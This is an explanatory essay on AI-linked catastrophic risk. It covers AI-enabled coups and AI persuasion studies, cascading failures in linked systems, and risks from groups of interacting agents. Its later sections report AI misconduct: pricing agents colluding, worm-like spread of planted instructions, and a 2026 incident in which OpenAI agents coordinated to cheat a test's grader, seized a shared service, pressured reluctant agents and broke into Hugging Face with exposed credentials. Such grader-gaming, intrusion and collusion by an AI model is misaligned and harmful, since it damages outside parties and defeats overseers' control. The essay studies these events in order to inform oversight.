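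Police forces that bought more of this technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, real example of a government relying less on people who could refuse orders. The purchases also helped the companies selling the technology, which had produced about 49% more software products within two years of a first contract that followed unrest.

Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A government that can discourage local protests might still fall to a split among its leaders or a mutiny in its army, and the study did not examine either.

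### Evidence on persuasion

A leader who wants to dismantle a democracy from within has to win elections or at least keep opposition weak. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better than skilled people at changing minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with AI about something non-political.

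| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Most then returned for about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but still finished 4.1 points behind it.

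AI seems to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

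In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new decision about donating. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot could repeat the conversation every week, but nobody yet knows whether repetition would make the effect last.

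The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes discussing ordinary policies. Changing someone's view of a policy is very different from persuading an officer to help close parliament. These results make it more plausible that AI could help a leader win votes, but they provide little evidence that it could persuade a country to accept a dictator. Davidson and colleagues leave that possibility out of their main analysis.

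### What could stop or end such a regime

Other countries might intervene. Davidson and colleagues' list of successful small coups includes one in Gabon in the 1960s, when 150 soldiers overthrew the president, but French troops soon restored him. Davidson and colleagues accept that if the plotters controlled only one country, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent. But they worry that the country with the best AI might come to dominate the others.

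*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one a year ahead of the other. While they grow by 10% a year, the leader is 10% richer. If AI later doubles both economies every year, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice as rich. But rivals would have time to react, and several already have nuclear weapons, which a richer country can't ignore.

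Rival companies with similar AI are also a check. They seem likely to keep up if present trends continue, since Epoch AI found the best open-weight models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed to match a given model falls about threefold each year, but they still expect capabilities to become more concentrated, because frontier models keep getting more expensive and AI may speed up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates AI research will bring as much progress as three years do now. If he is right, a company four months behind could be as far behind as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT. If progress stays closer to its present pace, exclusive access to the best AI looks much less dangerous, though an army of robots loyal to one leader would still be a threat.

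Dictators also make terrible mistakes, partly because people are afraid to give them bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials greatly exaggerated harvests, and tens of millions of people starved. But Mao ruled until he died, so a dictator's mistakes can be disastrous for a country without ending the regime. AI advisers might report more honestly than frightened officials, or they might learn to flatter the dictator.

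A ruler who replaced everyone with AI would also have to trust it completely. A commenter on the forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup of this kind would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters couldn't easily use people to control it. The result could still be an existential catastrophe, but the AI would be in charge instead of the ruler.

The broadest objection is that no regime lasts forever. Past totalitarian regimes ended because of outside forces, internal resistance or gradual changes in their values. A world government would have no outside enemies, and AI might prevent the other two, but it would have to do so extremely reliably. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. That rises to 37% if the yearly chance of falling is 0.1%, and to 90% if it is 0.01%. Even then, the regime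 would almost certainly fall within a million years. For a regime to be permanent, its yearly chance of falling would have to keep shrinking towards zero. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would be appalling, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity recovered afterwards.

### Who should have access to powerful AI

Letting very few people use dangerous AI could keep it away from terrorists, but it would also give those few an advantage over everyone else, which makes a coup easier. Strengthening governments to prevent catastrophes poses the same problem. Bostrom suggested that constant surveillance might be the only general protection against easily made weapons of mass destruction. Caplan warned that a world government set up to prevent global catastrophes could itself become totalitarian.

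Davidson and colleagues recommend a middle course in which access to AI depends on its capabilities. They would widely share AI that is good at planning and strategy, ideally with the public. People who protect critical systems would get hacking tools first. A company's employees and auditors would have access to its AI for doing AI research. Military AI would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it.

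Having several holders of the system instead of one probably reduces the danger of a coup a great deal, because the holders can watch one another. It adds much less to the danger from terrorists than releasing the system to everyone would, although someone could steal the system from any of the new holders. The holders also have to be independent, because ten agencies that all answer to the same president would provide little protection against that president.

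## How failures spread through linked systems

The argument from linked systems is that ordinary faults in machines that depend on one another could cause a catastrophe, even if no terrorist or would-be dictator intends one. Its best-known source is a theory of industrial accidents much older than modern AI.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), argued that some technologies will have major accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, operators thought the valve had closed, but the light tracked only the electrical signal to the valve, not its position. Other instruments suggested the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut the emergency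 supply, and about half the core melted.

None of these faults was remarkable alone. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning that its parts affected one another in ways the operators neither expected nor could see, and it was tightly coupled, which left them little time to work out what was happening. He thought the combination made accidents inevitable. A university has only the first property, because a cancelled lecture can be held a week later, and a dam has only the second, because people can predict where the water will go if it bursts.

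Adding safeguards doesn't always help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) applies the theory to the American power grid, where a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in measurements in Albany, over 1,000 kilometres away.

Automation by AI might increase both properties. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional program, but they can't tell from a neural network's parameters how it will react to an unusual input, such as a mistake by another AI. Software also acts in milliseconds, often too fast for a person to check. Better forecasting can remove slack, since a hospital that predicts its needs accurately can keep fewer spare supplies.

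AI could also make accidents less likely. A system that compared every instrument at Three Mile Island might have noticed the open valve. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) claims that AI changes the speed and complexity of existing risks, but offers no measurements. The net effect probably differs by industry.

### How one failure becomes many

Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. A single fault then leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the expected total, including the original fault, is

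1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99. A small change in R therefore matters far more when R is high. A company that raised R from 0.9 to 0.99 by cutting its spare capacity might notice nothing in its daily work, but the average cascade would be ten times as large.

If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a cascade may reach the whole network, though many won't. If each failure causes an average of 1.1 further failures, and the number varies randomly according to a Poisson distribution, about 82% of cascades die out by themselves. Operators would have a 38% chance of seeing five harmless failures in a row and could easily conclude that the system was safe.

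R can also change during a cascade. In an epidemic it falls as people become immune. In a power grid it can rise, because the current from a failed line moves to the remaining lines and may overload them.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked how a system can survive many shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different. In his model, each member of a network switches to a new state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. If banks fail when at least 18% of their trading partners fail, for example, a bank with five partners fails after losing one (20%), but a bank with six survives the same loss (about 17%). A single failure can spread across the network only if the banks that would fail after losing one partner form a large enough connected cluster.

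Adding links can therefore help or hinder the spread of failures. A failure can't spread far when there are very few links, and when there are very many, losing any one partner matters little. In Watts's equations for a random network with an 18% threshold, very large cascades are possible when the average number of links is between about 1 and 5.8. Near the top of that range, nearly all shocks die out quickly and a rare few spread through almost the entire network, so there are few medium-sized cascades to give warning.

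A bank in Watts's model can survive losing one partner because it has others. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled a power network and a computer network with no such substitutes. Each power station needs one particular computer to control it, and each computer needs one particular power station. When some stations fail, their computers fail too. Losing those computers cuts others off from the main computer network, so they also stop working, and the stations that depend on them fail. The process repeats until nothing more breaks.

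Two networks linked like this are much more fragile than one alone. If every node has four links on average, a single random network keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed, and the core shrinks gradually. The interdependent pair collapses once about 39% of the nodes in one network have failed. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to almost none.

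*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) uses the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003 as an example of this coupling between power and communications. But the model leaves out backups and repairs, which real systems have. A hospital with a generator doesn't fail the moment the grid does. Later work by Buldyrev and two colleagues, cited in *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (2022), found that weakening the dependence between the networks can make the collapse gradual again. Even partial backups may therefore prevent a sudden collapse.

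### Failing together without a chain

Systems can also fail at the same time because they share a flaw. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different AI systems to order medicines, and each system is down 1% of the time. If the faults are independent, all ten systems are down together for about one second every three trillion years (0.01¹⁰ of the time). If the hospitals all rely on one model that is down 1% of the time, they all lose it at once for more than three days a year.

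An individual hospital would notice no difference, because its system is down 1% of the time either way. Sharing a model even lowers the chance that at least one hospital is in trouble, from 9.6% to 1%. However, a hospital that runs out of medicine can normally borrow from its neighbours, but not if they have all run out too. Testing each hospital's system separately would not reveal this danger.

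Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared method of scoring people can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would. For example, if two employers use the same program, the second repeats the first one's mistakes. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to products that share only a component, such as an underlying model.

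Using different models may not make errors much more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies.

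In the same paper, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of this gap is reasonable, because careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak applicants.

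Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that whether models agree more than chance would predict depends heavily on what counts as chance. If some questions are hard for everyone, even independent models will tend to get them wrong together. Once Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially and sometimes disappeared. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not distinguish a hard question from a blind spot shared by nearly every model. For a hospital that wants a second model as a backup, the distinction may not matter much, because a backup that fails on the same cases as the first model isn't very useful.

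Some pairs of models seem to be better backups than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to measure how much the writing of 38 models had in common. They then scored how often pairs of models shared wrong answers on ten other tests, where zero means no more often than chance. The pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167, while the least similar scored 0.086. The pattern is mixed for computer code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs, but that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures.

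Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from different companies to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of that correlation comes from how forecasting errors are calculated. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be too high whenever an event failed to happen and too low whenever it did. Spiro also found no clear evidence that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, though the test could easily have missed a small effect.

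In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied how shared behaviour among AI models could affect a market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that could be explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remainders were correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Averaging the responses of any number of models would reduce the variance of this remainder by at most about half, as much as averaging two independent models would.

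The researchers then simulated a market. When the AI traders had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. When all of them received commentary that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high, they sold an asset they should have bought. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Real traders would see more varied news, so the experiment is better evidence of how such a failure could happen than of how often it would.

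### Four large failures

| Event | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 14 August 2003 | About 50 million people in Ontario and eight US states lost power | Up to four days in parts of the United States, with rolling blackouts in Ontario for over a week |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, about 9% below the previous day's close | Prices regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes |
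| CrowdStrike outage, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | About 99% of affected systems were back after ten days |
| Amazon Web Services outage, 20 October 2025 | A fault at data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world | About 15 hours |

The 2003 blackout combined hidden interactions with tight coupling. A software fault had silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not know that lines were touching overgrown trees and shutting off. When a line shut off, its current shifted to others. Automatic relays disconnected some overloaded lines to protect them, which increased the overload elsewhere. The failures built up for about an hour, but the final stage took seven minutes. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City.

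In the flash crash, two kinds of trading program reinforced each other. According to US regulators, an investment fund was using a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fall stopped after the exchange automatically paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's sale contributed to the crash.

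The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent a faulty update to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then, millions of machines could no longer start properly, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Amazon's outage began when two copies of a program that managed internet addresses interfered with each other. One copy was running late and wrote out-of-date instructions. The other then deleted them as obsolete, which left an important database service with no address. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but other Amazon services had built up such a backlog that they kept failing into the afternoon.

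These four failures are good evidence that automation can spread a fault faster than people can react. No one has shown that modern AI caused any of them, so they are not evidence that AI has made such failures more common. People repaired all four, which gives some reason to expect that engineers could recover from similar failures.

### Can careful organisations prevent such accidents?

Not everyone accepts that normal accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that had very few accidents despite doing dangerous work, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what advocates of this approach recommend, including independent backups, constant training and learning from near misses. They also want the people closest to a problem to have the authority to respond quickly.

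The two sides disagree most directly about backups. High-reliability theorists see them as the way to build a dependable system from undependable parts. Perrow thought they added complexity and could hide faults until several had built up. Either side can be right, depending on the backup. A spare generator with its own fuel adds little complexity, but a second AI that can overrule the first creates new ways for the two to interfere with each other.

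Perrow's theory is also hard to test. If a complex plant runs for 40 years without a disaster, his supporters can say its accident hasn't happened yet. Commercial flying seems to count against the theory, because it became far safer even as aircraft became more complex. But airlines and regulators learned from many crashes, none of which destroyed the whole industry. People can't learn in this way from a failure that strikes everywhere at once, or from one so rare that nobody has seen it.

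### Circuit breakers

A compromise is to accept that some parts will fail and limit how far each failure spreads. A circuit breaker does this by cutting a link automatically when something looks wrong. This lowers R in the formula, and it can also cap the damage. If engineers can split a network into 100 equal sections that work alone, a cascade that starts in one section destroys at most 1% of the network, however high R is within it. Quebec kept its power in 2003 largely because its links to neighbouring grids do not pass on sudden disturbances. After its 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to customers in stages, so that a fault would show up before it reached everyone.

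Badly designed circuit breakers can make a failure worse. In the 2003 blackout, relays disconnected individual lines to protect them, which spread the blackout across the grid. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted its stock market after large falls, then suspended it within four days. Critics said the rule encouraged investors to sell before a halt could trap them. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges halted trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

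A market can stop for 15 minutes without much harm, but a ventilator or a water supply can't. Breakers for vital services therefore need something to take over when they cut a link, such as a local backup or trained staff. Paying for backups and staff is hardest to justify when the automated system has worked well for years.

### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim connects ordinary breakdowns to existential risk. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilisation will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim adds that enough white and grey balls, which stand for beneficial and mixed technologies,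 could also be dangerous, because everything else may come to depend on each useful invention.

One of his examples is farming. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours if something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, imported computer chips and a distant server that controls its irrigation. A system that needs all its parts fails more often than any one of them. If 100 parts each have a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that at least one fails is 9.5%.

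Manheim says that a complete collapse has three preconditions:

1. People can't return to simpler systems, perhaps because the old equipment and skills have gone.
2. Failures are rare enough that people build systems too complex to repair or replace in time.
3. Failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on a single point.

Linked systems can share a dependency that the people relying on them haven't noticed. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for instance, carmakers discovered that their various paint suppliers all bought a pigment from the same factory. Companies also have too little reason to prevent such failures, because bankruptcy limits their own losses even when the damage to everyone else is far greater. Moderate spending on safety could even backfire, by preventing the small failures that would have warned people while leaving the large ones possible.

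Manheim presents this as a hypothesis and lists ways it could be wrong. New technology might favour robustness over efficiency, as some methods of distributed computing do. Societies might become rich enough to afford plenty of backups. Or people might learn to find hidden weaknesses before they cause trouble. AI could help find them, since a system that can search software for flaws might also search a supply chain for a shared factory. But AI could also make the first precondition more likely, if people stop learning how to do the work themselves.

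The claim that collapse is nearly certain is weaker than it sounds, because it has no time limit. A constant 0.01% yearly risk would also make collapse almost certain eventually, but the chance over the next century would be only about 1%. Manheim doesn't estimate how quickly the risk is growing, and he thinks it is probably not yet critical.

None of the four failures above met all of Manheim's preconditions. Electricity grids, markets and computers were down for hours or days, and people still had the equipment and skills to restart them. Repairs are harder when the tools for them have failed too. In October 2021, a mistake during maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet and disabled tools that its engineers needed. Staff reportedly couldn't get into some buildings because the door system used the same network. They fixed the fault in about six hours, with working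 roads, electricity and telephones outside. A collapse of the kind Manheim describes would also have to disable those, across so large an area that nobody elsewhere could restore them.

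## What happens when AI agents interact with one another

The programs behind the flash crash and the 2003 blackout followed fixed rules. AI agents can bargain, copy each other's methods and ask each other for help, so a group of them can behave in ways that nobody programmed. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, which can miss what a group will do.

Testing agents separately can miss a risk that arises when many of them communicate. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round a security control. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If a company then runs 10,000 agents, about ten of them will find the flaw. Only those ten can use it unless the agents can communicate, in which case one of them can pass it on to all the others.

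### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to.

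To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which have them pull over to the left. Together the models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, although each would have done well on its own country's roads. Models without this training failed in only two. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except when there is no time to communicate.

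Better communication may not prevent conflict, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing its owner's interests at other people's expense. In a 2024 experiment called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues had language models share a resource, such as the fish in a lake. Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish and the stock doubles every month up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, and the next month's catch empties the lake. The best of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of runs, though newer models may do better.

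Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Two agents hide the prices they would accept, so a sale that would suit both falls through |
| Network effects | One agent makes a factual error, and others repeat it until it looks well established |
| Selection pressures | Companies keep whichever agents win the most negotiations, and end up with aggressive ones |
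| Destabilising dynamics | Trading agents sell because other agents are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents turn down a good deal because neither can prove it will keep its word |
| Emergent agency | Someone splits a forbidden job among several agents, and each part looks harmless |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker hijacks one agent and uses it to mislead the rest |

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

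Customers lose out if shops' pricing programs learn not to compete on price. Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn this by themselves in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simple learning programs sold competing products in a simulated market. In each round they saw the previous round's prices, chose new ones and learned from their own profits. They could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

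The programs usually earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that they could have made by acting as a monopoly. For example, if competition would bring in £100 and a monopoly £200, they would make between £170 and £190. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and then both gradually raised their prices again. This response makes undercutting unprofitable, and human cartels deter their members from undercutting in the same way.

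These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, so it was doubtful that the result would matter to real shops. Language models need far fewer. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Prices settled above the competitive level, although the instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in wording affected prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

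Some evidence comes from real markets. Many German petrol stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research which found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28%, but only if both had adopted the software. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in their pricing.

Collusion between AI systems could do more harm by weakening safety oversight than by raising petrol prices. Developers hope to use some AI systems to supervise others, which works only if the supervisor doesn't collude with the system it monitors. A supervisor might leave misconduct unreported, or two systems might hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

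### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also pass on instructions that their owners never gave. An agent reads web pages, emails and other agents' messages, and may treat a command in any of them as part of its job. If the command includes an order to send it to other agents, it can spread like a computer worm.

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. The researchers planted a doctored image in one agent's memory, and almost all the agents eventually became infected and produced harmful output. The agents all ran on copies of one model, and a mixed population would probably have been harder to infect. Gu and colleagues also proved that such an outbreak dies out if agents recover quickly enough relative to how fast it spreads, but they had no practical way to speed up recovery enough.

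### The Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they influenced one another on a large scale outside any planned experiment. The most detailed account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

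OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

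OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but the agents had access to a shared internal service. Late on 8 July, one agent used it to post a request for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the messages were about how to cheat. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without completing the tasks. They did not submit these answers right away because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the grader would check how they got them. METR found that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks immediately. Instead, they spent days trying to get round the check they expected, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

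One agent did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the message board, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work traceable to it. Agents also set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing risky actions. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Some agents also helped the others by running experiments that could reveal how the grader worked but might make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left and sometimes pressured reluctant ones. METR thinks the group achieved things that one agent probably could not have, even in a very long run, although it did no experiments to confirm this. A test of a single agent would not reveal this self-sacrifice, because there would be no other agents to help.

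The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about the test. On 10 July one of them found and shared working login details that users had left exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent extracted private data, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined the attack.

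Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. But when METR later studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, learning about the grader seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them. Agents could have more than one reason for joining. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the grader, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to sort the reasons, and did not check the results in detail.

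Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but they rarely stopped. One refused to take part and described the activity as malicious. Another carried on but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

### How people discovered and stopped it

The attack was mostly over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running at once, including all 11 main coordinators, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the break-in three days later without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

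On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems. Staff investigated and found stolen Hugging Face login details. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI then stopped the test, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI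 said its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the messages.

The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. They also tried to alter some code, but the change never reached the company's products. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune reported. Agents that were trying to might have done far more harm with the same access. METR did not investigate whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident provides little evidence about whether such a group could cause a global catastrophe.

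### How unplanned the coordination was

Nobody told the agents to form a group or attack another company, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, for which it normally provides an official tool. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found rare cases in which agents had learned to communicate by improvised means without the tool, and the training had rewarded them for it. The incident is therefore good evidence that training in teamwork can carry over to situations where nobody wants teamwork, but weaker evidence that agents without such training would organise themselves.

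About 95% of the agents ran on this research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also made. Their similarity may have made cooperation unusually easy. METR noticed that agents often understood cryptic messages at once, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. They also had the same goal, and agents from rival companies, working for customers with opposing interests, might have been less helpful to one another. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but those reports don't show that different companies' agents would work together.

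Agents can cooperate without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used it to regain control of the service, and then gained control of part of OpenAI's research computing. Switching off a group of agents may therefore leave its discoveries available to the next group.

### Proposals for governing groups of agents

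Hammond and colleagues want developers to test agents in groups and to study how well the results match what happens in real use. But no developer could test every combination. Even 20 kinds of agent can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and some behaviour may appear only when hundreds of agents interact.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that agents are on course to form a vast economy that nobody has designed, closely connected to the human one. They want people to design it deliberately and control how easily trouble in the agents' markets can spread to the human economy. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and other colleagues warn that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills, where testing each agent separately would miss it. They suggest confining such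 networks to controlled markets with audits, reputations for agents and human oversight.

Market rules work best on agents that try to protect their own interests. A fine or a bad reputation might deter an agent that needed money or future work from cheating. But some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own scores to help the group, so penalties on individual agents might not have stopped them. Penalties on their owners look more promising, since a company has money to lose and can change how it trains its agents.

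Another proposal is to give each agent an ID that shows who is responsible for it. If OpenAI's agents had carried IDs, Hugging Face could have called the company on the first day. But an agent breaking into a system has no reason to show its ID, so services would have to turn away agents that don't show one. Even that might not have kept these agents out, because they used people's login details. People and agents also have to check the IDs, and METR found one agent that acted on another's signed message, apparently without verifying the signature.

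METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether copies of a model colluded, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and investigators would need extensive access to the company.

It is also possible that ordinary security and liability rules are enough. OpenAI concluded that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommended several independent layers of protection. In its preliminary tests, the software and instructions from its public coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and outsiders have not confirmed this result. But its staff could probably have prevented the attack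 by stopping the test after the June alarm, without any new theory of how agents interact.

Layers of protection are less effective against a group than against a single agent. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But if 1,000 agents each make one attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that agent can then share the method with the others. Preventing this would require much stronger layers, or staff who notice the failed attempts in time.

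Liability is fairly straightforward when one company runs all the agents. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Delangue, its chief executive, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but a company can be liable for carelessness alone. Responsibility would be harder to assign if agents from many companies each contributed a little to the harm. Competition law already has a similar problem with pricing programs, because it usually requires proof of an agreement, and programs can keep prices high without making one.

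## How automation could escalate a war

OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it ran all of them. If two hostile armies' automated systems began reacting to each other, nobody would be in charge of both. Each side would also be reluctant to switch its systems off first, in case the other attacked.

A war between great powers could make an existential catastrophe more likely even if it did not directly cause one. For example, it might push countries to use weapons of mass destruction or invent worse ones (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*).

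### Flash wars

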